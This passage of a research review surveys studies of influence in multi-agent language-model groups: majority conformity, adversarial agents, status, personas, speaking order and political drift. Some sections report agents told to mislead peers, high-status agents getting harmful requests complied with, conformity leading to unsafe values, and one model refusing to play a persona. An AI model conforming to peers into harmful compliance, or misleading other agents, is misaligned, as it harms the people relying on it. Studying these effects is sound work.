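To find these sizes, De Marzo and colleagues measured the force in larger and larger groups and looked for the size at which it met the requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. There is less direct evidence of how quickly large groups agree, because the preprint's timings for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run with 1,000 agents and three with 500. The evidence is stronger for groups of 50, in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, with about ten updates per agent,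 while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

Models with higher MMLU scores could generally reach consensus in larger groups. A university press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, states that all ten models tended to follow the majority, but the preprint reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the curve and leaned slightly against the majority when the two camps were close in size. Miscounting is unlikely to explain why the majority had less influence in large groups, since the models' performance on simple counting tasks didn't vary much with list length.

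The tally is the only thing in the prompt that distinguishes the options, so following the majority isn't a mistake here. It may not be social influence either, since seeing a letter repeated could by itself make the model more likely to produce that letter. Experimenters can test this by removing the agents' names.

Whether large groups struggle to agree also depends on the rules of the interaction. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a game in which agents meet in random pairs and earn a reward for choosing the same word. Larger populations were more predictable in this game. The population size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The agents saw only their own recent encounters, and their leanings towards particular words were not cancelled out.

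Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, mentions two follow-up preprints which suggest that following the majority can lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values.

### The ability, length and style of the argument

Arguments can add to the influence of numbers. Ko and colleagues tested the effect of ability by changing the model behind the adversaries. The representative didn't know which model had written what, so any difference had to come from the text. Their name for the effect, "perceived expertise", is a little misleading because no agent had a title or a reputation.

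With three adversaries on MMLU-Pro, a Qwen2.5 7B representative scored 29.9% when the adversaries ran on the same model and 22.6% when they ran on Qwen2.5 14B. A 14B representative scored 37.4% against 7B adversaries and 31.3% against 14B adversaries. The difference was much larger on the MetaTool questions that ask only whether a request needs a tool, where the 14B representative scored 39% against three 7B adversaries and 9% against three 14B adversaries.

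A stronger model may be better both at arguing and at following an order to mislead. But GPT-4o was a less effective adversary on MMLU-Pro than Qwen2.5 14B, against both Qwen representatives. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily swayed by their own family, perhaps because the style is familiar. The evidence is mixed. Gemma 3 12B, from another family, did as much damage to the small Qwen model on MMLU-Pro as Qwen2.5 14B did, and GPT-4o did more on BBQ. Some models may just write more convincing falsehoods than others, or be more willing to write them.

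To test the effect of length, a single adversary wrote anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. The cost to the representative depended heavily on the task:

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, one sentence | Three paragraphs | Qwen2.5 14B, one sentence | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, answer not in the text | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| BBQ gender, answer in the text | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
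| BBQ race, answer in the text | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 35.5% | 33.5% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, social science | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |

The 14B model lost about ten points on BBQ questions it could have answered from the text, and almost nothing elsewhere. Ko and colleagues compare the effect of a long argument to that of adding adversaries. The comparison holds for the 7B model on gender questions with the answer in the text, where the long argument did about as much damage as a second adversary. For the 14B model, a second adversary did considerably more damage than the long argument.

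Length itself may not be the cause. The 14B adversary's argument on these BBQ questions grew from about 55 words to 250, so the longer version may also have given more reasons. The experiment did not test arguments lengthened with empty padding, and it would be risky to guess the effect, because the padding test by Hao and colleagues gave opposite results for two models.

In the last experiment, three adversaries stressed their credibility, their logic or an emotional appeal. These styles didn't help them much against Qwen2.5 7B, which sometimes did slightly better than it had against ordinary arguments. Qwen2.5 14B was more susceptible. Claims of expertise and displays of logic lowered its accuracy in every subject area of MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it by up to seven points on BBQ questions whose text didn't contain the answer. Style made no difference when the text did contain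 the answer.

The arguments changed in length by only about five words, so length can't explain these results. But the comparison may understate the effect of style, because the ordinary adversaries were already told to sound persuasive, and some of their prompts called for an authoritative tone or allowed appeals to fake authority. Ko and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that more capable models are more sensitive to rhetoric, but two sizes of a single model family are weak evidence for that.

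### High and low status

An agent can also have authority because of the role it is given. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents jobs of unequal status, such as principal and teacher, judge and lawyer, or head chef and sous chef. Each agent also had a short personal description. Human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5% of a sample of these pairs. The two agents in each conversation ran on the same model and talked for up to 15 turns.

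Earlier research on small groups of people found that leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than others do. When GPT-4.1 agents worked on a joint task, words like "I" and "me" made up 2.3% of the junior agent's words and 1.7% of the senior agent's. Words like "we" and "our" made up 2.9% of the junior agent's words and 3.7% of the senior agent's. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. The two Llama 3.1 models showed differences in the same direction, but of less than 0.2 percentage points, and Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium showed none.

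People also tend to match the style of the person they are talking to, especially someone of higher status. Vijjini and colleagues looked for this in agents' use of eight kinds of common words, such as articles and prepositions. They first measured how often agents in each job used these words among equals. For example, pronouns might make up 1% of the words between principals and 4% between teachers. A principal talking to a teacher then counts as matching if its pronoun rate is closer to 4% than to 1%, and the reverse holds for the teacher.

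The Llama, Qwen and Phi agents matched their partners on six to seven of the eight kinds of words. The juniors matched slightly more than the seniors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so this isn't evidence that status gave the seniors influence over style. The GPT agents matched their partners on about four of the eight.

The high scores are odd, though. Both speakers in the example count as matching only if the principal ends up above 2.5% and the teacher below it, so the principal must now use more pronouns than the teacher. Two agents that met in the middle wouldn't qualify. Scores near seven for both sides therefore suggest that the speakers largely swapped styles, which isn't what people usually mean by accommodation. A simpler explanation may be that agents write differently when their partner has a different job.

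Persuasion and harmful compliance matter more for group decisions. In the persuasion tests, each conversation opened with an exchange from a collection of persuasive dialogues, with either the senior or the junior agent as the persuader. In the compliance tests, one agent asked the other for something a model should refuse. GPT-5 judged whether the listener was persuaded or had complied, and human raters agreed with it in roughly four out of five cases.

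Vijjini and colleagues then repeated the conversations with an extra instruction that defined the effect being tested and told the agents to show a high degree of it, a low degree, or none. They defined authority bias, for example, as giving more weight to statements from someone of higher status. The table shows the results without the instruction and with the instruction to show none. In each cell, the first figure is for a low-status speaker and the second for a high-status one.

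| Model | Persuasion, no instruction | Persuasion, told to show no authority bias | Compliance, no instruction | Compliance, told to show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% / 26.6% | 15.8% / 20.7% | 7.0% / 9.0% | 5.3% / 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% / 30.9% | 19.4% / 23.8% | 8.1% / 11.5% | 6.0% / 8.2% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% / 24.7% | 14.3% / 20.1% | 6.4% / 8.7% | 5.0% / 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% / 18.5% | 13.9% / 15.9% | 5.8% / 7.9% | 4.8% / 6.6% |
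| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 2.1% | 6.1% / 9.8% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% / 18.2% | 1.6% / 1.8% | 5.2% / 7.4% | 0.2% / 0.3% |

Without the instruction, the senior agent had the advantage in every model. The advantage was largest early in the conversation and shrank a little as it went on. It was two to six percentage points for persuasion and two to four for compliance, which is modest next to the effect of a hostile majority in Ko's experiments. It can't be attributed to status alone, because only the opening was the same in both conditions. After that, a model playing a principal may have argued differently from the same model playing a teacher.

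Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models show less authority bias. Their evidence from Llama is shaky because they report two persuasion rates for the high-status Llama 3.1 70B agent, 18.5% in the main results and 22.5% in the appendix. With the higher figure, the high-status agent's advantage is 5.6 points, almost the same as in the 8B model. A separate comparison of Qwen models supports the conclusion better, because the advantage fell from 4.7 points in the 7B model to 1.8 in the 72B model.

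Asking for no bias had very different effects on the open models and the GPT models. The four open models became somewhat harder to persuade, but the senior agent kept most of its advantage in persuasion, and it also kept its advantage in getting harmful requests through. In the GPT models, both advantages almost vanished, but so did persuasion and compliance overall. Less compliance with harmful requests is good, but the drop in persuasion is less clearly good, because junior agents had persuaded GPT-5 in 15.7% of conversations and now did so in 1.6%. The instruction to ignore rank seems to have made the listener ignore arguments as well. In relative terms, the senior agent's persuasion rate was still 13% higher than the junior agent's, compared with 16% higher before, though the ratio is very uncertain at rates this low.

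Pronouns showed the opposite pattern. When the instruction asked for no difference, the small open models showed none, but most of them had shown little to begin with. The GPT models still differed, and the gap in the use of "we" even widened, from 0.7 to 1.1 points for GPT-4.1 and from 0.6 to 0.7 for GPT-5. Style matching didn't change consistently with the instruction, and in several cases agents matched less when asked for a low degree of it than when asked for none. This may reflect the instruction more than the habit, since an agent can refuse a request on purpose but would have trouble adjusting its rate of prepositions relative to an average it never sees.

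### Personas and trust

Personas can affect influence even when they don't imply a rank. *From Single to Societal*, a November 2025 study, gave agents personas from different social groups and had them solve problems together and try to persuade one another. It measured trustworthiness (how readily other agents accept an agent's opinion) and insistence (how strongly an agent sticks to its own). In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, trustworthiness would correspond roughly to the weight listeners give a speaker, and insistence to the speaker's stubbornness.

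In the study, agents with personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and white people, were less trusted and less insistent, both of which reduce an agent's influence. Agents also favoured their in-group, giving way more often to others who shared their persona. These biases appeared across several models, group sizes and numbers of rounds.

Favouring one's own group is a common human habit that models could have learned from human text. Lower trust in men and white people is harder to explain that way, because models that simply copied the prejudices in their training text would probably trust historically advantaged groups more. Post-training to discourage prejudice may have overcorrected, or the models may have drawn on the large amount of writing that criticises those prejudices. In both cases the bias would still come from training, and testing base models with the same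 personas could help to tell the two explanations apart.

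## Does the agent that speaks first have more influence?

Experimenters can change the speaking order while keeping the agents, questions and prompts the same. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) did this in *When Order Matters*, using sequential discussions between one stronger and two weaker agents. The stronger agent's answer prevailed far more often when that agent spoke first than when it spoke last.

### A stronger agent in first and last place

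Xu and colleagues formed groups of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They combined each of five weaker models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) with each of two stronger ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash), making ten pairings in which the stronger agent was always a Gemini model. Each group answered 200 questions from each of MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems), plus the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. The agents spoke once per round for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer.

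To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also had each model answer alone. Call the strong model's solo answer $a_S$, the weak model's solo answer $a_W$, and the group's final answer $a_F$. Among the questions where $a_S \neq a_W$, the strong agent's influence is

$$\frac{\#(a_F = a_S)}{\#(a_F = a_S) + \#(a_F = a_W)}$$

If the two sides disagree on 100 questions and the group ends with the strong agent's answer on 60, the weak agents' answer on 30 and a third answer on 10, the strong agent's influence is 60/90, or 67%. About 45% of the questions counted towards this measure. On the rest, the two sides agreed from the start or the group ended with a third answer.

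| Questions | Strong agent's influence, speaking first | Speaking last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

On average, speaking first raised the strong agent's influence by 21.01 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 2.34. Influence rose in all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark, though in one by only 0.1 points. Accuracy rose in 30 combinations and fell in eight.

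The accuracy gain is much smaller partly because 21 points on 45% of the questions amounts to about nine questions in every hundred. The weak agents were right on some of those, and both sides were wrong on others.

Discussion helped the strong agent whether it spoke first or last. If the agents had voted on their solo answers, the two weak copies would have won nearly every disagreement, but with discussion the strong agent won 59% of them even when it spoke last. Speaking last hurt it less when its lead in solo accuracy was larger. That lead averaged 21 points, and each additional point reduced the effect of speaking order on influence by about 0.4 points.

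The effect was smallest on algebra, perhaps because a late speaker can work out the answer itself and notice that the earlier answers are wrong. It was largest on SuperGPQA, where many questions depend on specialist knowledge.

The prompts may have enlarged the effect. They asked every speaker after the first to examine "your solution" and give "an updated answer", even in round one, when that speaker had no solution to update. The reply format also put the answer before the justification, so a model that didn't reason privately had to pick a letter before writing any reasons. The groups beat the strong model's solo accuracy of 62.3% in both speaking orders, but that model had only one attempt on its own, and the study had no baseline in which it revised its own answer.

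### Position and majority pressure change together

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias and compare it to the first-advocate effect in human groups. Their design changes more than who speaks first, though. Suppose the strong agent would answer B on its own and the weak agents would answer H. This is what each speaker reads in round one:

| Turn | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
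|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong agent reads nothing | Weak agent reads nothing |
| 2 | Weak agent reads B | Weak agent reads H, its own preferred answer |
| 3 | Weak agent reads B and the other weak agent's answer | Strong agent reads H twice |

A strong agent that goes first faces the weak agents one at a time. If the first weak agent gives in and answers B, the second sees two answers of B. A strong agent that goes last usually faces two agents that already agree, so it has to overcome a majority as well as an earlier answer. The 21 points combine the effect of speaking order with the effect of facing a majority.

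In one published transcript, for example, the agents were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two copies of Flash Lite that had both chosen the thickness of the key, it chose thickness too, without proposing the answer it had given alone, and all three agents kept thickness to the end. The transcript can't show whether one earlier answer would have been enough to change Flash's choice.

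Xu and colleagues kept the weak agents next to each other so that their relationship to one another would stay the same in both orders. Putting the strong agent in the middle would have helped separate the two causes, because that agent would then have read only one opposing answer.

### Telling the last speaker to hold its ground

Xu and colleagues then left the strong agent in last place and tried to restore its influence with personality prompts. They used two of the Big Five personality traits, agreeableness (accommodating others) and extraversion (being assertive and expressive). Each prompt set one trait to high or low and added a matching instruction. For example, an agent with low agreeableness was told to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided".

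The table shows the change in percentage points relative to the same groups without a personality prompt:

| Who received the prompt | Trait | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Low agreeableness | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent | High agreeableness | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents | Low agreeableness | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents | High agreeableness | +3.8 | 0.0 |
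| Strong agent | Low extraversion | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| Strong agent | High extraversion | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Weak agents | Low extraversion | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| Weak agents | High extraversion | +3.9 | +0.1 |

Prompting the strong agent to be less agreeable restored a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last. In the example about keys, the strong agent kept its answer, and both weak agents switched to that answer in round two. But letting the strong agent speak first works better and needs no extra prompt. Both remedies require knowing which agent is stronger, since making the weak agents stubborn lowered accuracy.

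Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues made the strong agent disagreeable and the weak agents agreeable, the strong agent's influence reached 71.4%, three points higher than with the first change alone, but accuracy was almost a point lower. The weak agents are sometimes right when the strong agent is wrong, and a group that always follows the strong agent loses those correct answers.

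Most of this effect probably came from the prompt's direct instruction about when to change an answer, rather than from personality. In a check with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, a simpler prompt named the trait without saying how to treat other agents' answers. The strong agent's influence then differed by only four points between low and high agreeableness, averaged over the four benchmarks. With the full prompt, the difference for the same pair was 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA-Diamond.

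Oddly, prompting either side to be high or low in extraversion reduced that side's influence. Both versions of the prompt describe how to behave "when you choose to revise", which may have made revision seem expected. A prompt that set every trait to neutral would have helped to test this, but the comparison groups had no personality prompt. High extraversion made agents write longer justifications but didn't give them more influence.

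### Two agents and no majority

A group of two has no majority, so it allows a cleaner test of speaking order. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models judge the 1,000 posts that most divided human commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and they had up to four rounds to agree. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced.

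Under the parallel protocol, the models differed enormously in how often they changed their first verdict. The published rates are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the pair agreed at once and had nothing to discuss. The last column divides them by the share on which the pair disagreed:

| Pair | Disagreed in round one | Model | Changed its verdict, all dilemmas | As a share of disagreements |
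|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| | | GPT | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude | 34.1% | 73% |
| | | Gemini | 33.3% | 71% |
| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |
| | | GPT | 0.6% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 seems to hardly ever change its answer here, but it readily followed Claude under the sequential protocol. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed in round one nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately. Gemini also followed its partner when it spoke second, agreeing with either model about 90% of the time, compared with 53% or 54% when they answered separately.

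When Claude spoke after GPT, the two agreed in round one on only 40% of dilemmas, compared with 66% when they answered separately. Reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to give the same one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, but a difference this large over 1,000 dilemmas is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps Claude interpreted a request to deliberate as a request for a different view.

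Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined their experiments in a statistical model that separates inertia from conformity within a round. The model measures inertia as the factor that multiplies an agent's odds of giving a verdict if it gave the same verdict in the previous round. It measures conformity as the factor that multiplies the next speaker's odds of giving a verdict for each agent that has just given it.

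| Model | Own previous verdict | Each matching verdict earlier in the round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

GPT is therefore the most stubborn of the three and also the most conforming. It tends to follow others before it has answered and to stick to its answer afterwards. That would give the first speaker an advantage even without a majority, because its listeners have not yet committed to an answer.

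Other experiments also suggest that an agent is especially influenced by its own earlier answer. When Qian ordered one agent to oppose whatever the other had said, the probability of Qwen3.8-27B's chosen option fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Batra and colleagues found that the influence of identical text on an agent changed substantially when the prompt attributed the text to that agent instead of another.

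The first speaker's advantage seems to depend on whether the second agent repeats or contradicts its answer. In groups of three, when GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT favoured, that the poster was not at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Under the parallel protocol, GPT also revised its verdicts more often when Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to change their verdicts, within reason, for the sake of agreement. Its revision rate rose fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini, but the share of discussions between GPT and Claude that ended in agreement rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. In some discussions, both agents changed their verdicts at the same time and swapped positions, which is much less likely when the second agent can see what the first has decided.

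### When later replies weigh more

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* reports that later positions have more influence, which appears to contradict all this. Its experiments use the parallel protocol with ten copies of a model and vary only the order of the others' replies in each copy's prompt.

Putting the correct replies last raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 41% to 64% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 82% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose three points for GPT-4o mini and did not change for Qwen-Plus, which already scored 94%. This ordering requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A method that can be used without the answers, placing last the reply that most other agents agreed with, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by less than two points.

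A further test separates the effect of the replies' order from the effect of their number. The experimenters collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect replies to each of three logic puzzles and showed Qwen2.5-7B all 80 replies to each puzzle. The model answered the three puzzles correctly 0%, 4% and 2% of the time when the incorrect replies came last, and 94%, 100% and 78% of the time when the correct ones did. Adding about five to ten incorrect replies after 40 correct ones was enough to lower accuracy to around half. The effect is very large, but the experimenters tested only three puzzles and two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B.

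Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of order. In *Key Decision-Makers*, the replies are already written when an agent reads them, so reordering them changes only their position in the text. Later replies have more influence in that setup, perhaps because of how transformers weigh recent text. In a sequential discussion, the first message also affects what the other agents write.

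If the first agent answers B and the next two follow it, the most recent messages in the prompt also give B when the first agent speaks again. A tendency to favour recent text would then help the first speaker's answer. The same tendency could help the last speaker, but only if that agent still holds its own answer when it speaks. In the discussion about keys, the strong agent had given up its answer before anyone else could read it.

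Researchers could test this explanation by having every agent write down a private answer, showing each agent its own answer, and then running the discussion in turns. If the first speaker's advantage comes from reaching agents that haven't yet committed to an answer, the advantage should shrink considerably. GPT's resistance under the parallel protocol suggests that it would, at least for that model.

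### Tasks where going first brings no lasting advantage

Which position matters also depends on how the group produces its answer. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) describes groups of three small models, from the Qwen, LLaMA and Smol families, that work on a problem in turn, with later agents having more responsibility for the result. When agents could see only part of the earlier work, groups scored 48% or 56% on MMLU if Smol, the smallest model, went last, and 74% to 78% otherwise. A weak agent in last place lowers accuracy much more here than in a group that votes. Many other systems use a judge to decide instead of a vote or the last speaker. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* reports that 39.1% of the systems it surveys do this. The judge usually reads the whole discussion, so the order of messages could affect its decision too.

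Going first can even be a disadvantage when the others have information that the first speaker needs. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three Qwen3.5-9B agents with different tastes planned a trip together and voted on one another's proposals. Each group met three times, and the agents rotated speaking positions. When their tastes conflicted, the group accepted the second and third speakers' proposals more often than the first speaker's. Later speakers had already seen what the others wanted and rejected, whereas the first speaker usually had to ask before it could make a successful proposal. When the agents wanted much the same thing, position made no significant difference.

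Similarly, *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings while protecting private information, found that first and later speakers did almost equally well. The first speaker's schedule was 1.84 points worse than the ideal one, compared with 1.86 for later speakers. Speaking first mainly affected how much private information an agent revealed.

An early advantage may also fade in a long discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama 3.2 agents the personas of a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics. They ran the debate in all six possible speaking orders, each time with opening statements, ten rounds of debate and closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

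Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who started.

The request for a closing statement may have contributed to this. When Bandaru and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary round in a separate comparison, the Republican agents' attitudes shifted much less at the end. But the personas also gave the agents a reason to keep disagreeing, and so more chances to undo an early shift. In Xu's groups, agreement had mostly levelled off by the fourth round, and once all three agents had settled on the first speaker's answer, none of them was arguing for another.

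## Do some opinions win whoever argues for them?

An opinion can have an advantage regardless of which agent argues for it. Suppose agent 1 argues that a city should ban cars from its centre, agent 2 argues against, and the pair ends up supporting the ban. If the experimenter swaps their positions and the pair supports the ban again, the advantage comes from the opinion, not the agent. An agent's listening weight for a peer is then higher when the peer's opinion lies in one direction than when it lies equally far in the other.

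Models can also favour non-political opinions. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) had agents decide whether to fund an item fully, partially or not at all. The agents' opinions depended on their caution about spending, their ethical concerns and their tendency to seek consensus.

### Agreeing with the statement

In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) simulated debates about the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship. An agent could accept, reject or ignore another agent's argument. The populations consistently converged, mostly on agreement with the statement under debate.

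Cau and Pansanella argue that this was selective persuasion and not blind conformity. Agents were more likely to accept an opinion if it was more favourable to the statement. If they had simply copied whoever they had just heard, those who agreed with the statement would have switched as readily as those who disagreed. Their behaviour also didn't fit bounded confidence, a rule from models of human opinion in which people listen only to views close to their own. For example, if a disagreeing agent accepts an agreeing agent's argument 30% of the time, and the reverse happens 10% of the time, their meetings produce three converts to agreement for every convert to disagreement. Agreement could then take over even if it started as the minority view.

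This asymmetry is good evidence against indiscriminate copying, but weaker evidence for persuasion. A model that tends to answer "agree" to any statement would show the same pattern, and De Marzo and colleagues had to abandon "yes" and "no" as options because of a similar bias. Reversing the statement can separate the two explanations. If agents mostly agree that the ship is the same, and in other debates mostly agree that it is different, then neither view has an advantage. In these simulations, agreement tended to prevail however the statement was framed, so a tendency to agree probably explains a good part of the result.

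*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the control needed to separate an agent's opinion from its habit of agreeing. Two agents discuss a topic, and the experimenters ask each one to rate both a statement and its negation from −2 to +2. They then remove the question from the agent's context so that it can't affect the discussion. Half the difference between the two ratings can serve as a simple measure of the agent's opinion, and half their sum as a measure of its habit of agreeing. An agent that answers +1 to both statements has an opinion of 0 and a habit of +1.

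Cau and Pansanella also found that fallacies, especially irrelevant arguments and appeals to credibility, affected opinions, which suggests that the content of the messages mattered. But the agents wrote the fallacies themselves, and they may have written more when arguing for the side that was going to win anyway.

### Pairs that start out in agreement

If two agents hold the same strong opinion, neither gives the other a reason to change. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) tested this in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*. They gave both agents in a pair the same strongly liberal or strongly conservative view on one of eight American political topics, such as abortion or gun control, and had them exchange 20 short messages. Llama 3 70B rated the stance of each message on a five-point scale. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and side. The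 nine models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024 or earlier.

Agents often wrote messages supporting the opposite side, and most of these shifts went from conservative to liberal. When Mixtral agents discussed climate change, 92% of conservative pairs shifted and no liberal pairs did. Rates were similar in larger conservative groups: 96% with five agents and 86% with ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives.

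Conformity can't explain the first shift in a conversation, because the other agent still held the original view and conforming would have meant keeping it. It could explain why the second agent then shifted too, but often only one of the two did.

Coppolillo and colleagues compared this with a common test of single models. They gave one agent the same persona and asked it ten times how much it agreed with a typical statement from its own side. Most models stayed in character, and only Gemma 1.1 and GPT-3.5 leaned liberal.

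The comparison probably exaggerates what conversation adds. The single-agent score is an average over ten answers, while the conversation score uses the largest shift in each conversation. If 5% of messages stray to the other side, the average hardly moves, but the chance of at least one stray among 20 messages is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

This doesn't explain why the strays mostly went in one direction. But it means that a single agent writing ten messages by itself might also have drifted, and the study didn't include that control. The one-question test doesn't detect the drift, but a longer test of a single model might.

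The script could also turn one slip into a lasting change. Whenever the rater detected a new opinion, the script rewrote the agent's instructions to match, so the agent was then instructed to argue for the other side.

The results also depended on which model rated the conversations. On Mixtral's climate conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash found drift in 93% of the conservative pairs, almost the same share as Llama, but also in 30% of the liberal pairs, where Llama had found none. The leftward drift therefore looks well supported, but it is less certain that the drift is one-sided.

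### Groups that drifted right

In Zou's experiments, by contrast, a majority was more likely to shift from left to right than from right to left, and three of the four models drifted right overall. But most of the 9,600 groups in the main analysis discussed mathematics, and the 3,200 that discussed politics drew on just 20 statements.

Each agent had the profile of a real person, including their politics. It voted to agree or disagree with a statement, wrote a two-sentence message, and read messages from its neighbours in a network. The prompt grouped these messages by whether the persona tends to agree or disagree with their sources.

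| | Coppolillo and colleagues | Zou |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Usually 2 agents | 32 agents |
| Opinions at the start | Identical and strong | Mixed, often weak |
| Political material | 8 polarising topics | 20 statements that split the agents |
| Measurement | A model rates each message on five points | Each agent votes five times, agree or disagree |
| What counts as drift | A message for the opposite side | A change in the group's overall opinion |
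| Models | Nine, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Usual direction | Left | Right |

No model appears in both columns, so the difference could come from the models or equally from almost anything else in the table. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) argues that experimenters must run different models under a matched protocol before attributing a drift to the model.

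The choice of statements is a plausible explanation. Zou kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most, which would tend to remove statements on which a model's own leaning overrides the personas. Coppolillo and colleagues didn't filter their topics this way, and one topic was whether human activity is the main cause of global warming. An agent that drifts left on that question is also drifting towards the scientific consensus. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), a study of five models, found that misleading signs of consensus were concentrated on claims about settled facts. Settled facts can't explain all of the drift, though, because GPT-4o's largest shift was on healthcare, and Llama's and Qwen's were on legalising marijuana.

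The wording of the statements could also affect the measured drift. Agreeing that "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy" counts as a move to the right, while agreeing that stricter gun laws would reduce violent crime counts as a move to the left. If a set contains more statements of the first kind, models that become more likely to agree with any statement will appear to drift right.

Starting positions can also create a drift to the right even if groups aren't especially drawn there. If 70 groups start on the left and 30 on the right, and a tenth of each switch sides, seven groups move right and three move left. In the other experiment, conservative pairs could only move left or stay put, but liberal pairs had just as much room to move right and mostly didn't. That makes the leftward result harder to explain as a simple drift towards the middle.

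Neither result supports a general claim that language models in groups move left or right. A fair comparison would use the same models and statements in both set-ups and include each statement's negation.

### The naming game

Political opinions come with arguments, facts and personas. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, removed all of these and studied how a group settles on one of two words. Their naming game, the word-matching game that NERDS describes, works as follows:

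1. The script picks two agents at random from the population and gives them a pair of words, such as "her" and "his".
2. Each agent chooses a word without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent sees what the other chose and remembers its last five encounters.
5. The script picks another two agents and repeats the process until nearly all recent encounters have produced a match, or a time limit runs out.

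The prompt instructs an agent to maximise its own points and doesn't mention a wider population. The agent's memory is empty at the start, so its first choice shows its individual leaning. Its later choices can also depend on its history.

An agent can have 1,365 different memories, counting the empty one. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated large populations by drawing from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. All agents in a population used the same model (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B), and the study covered 11 word pairs.

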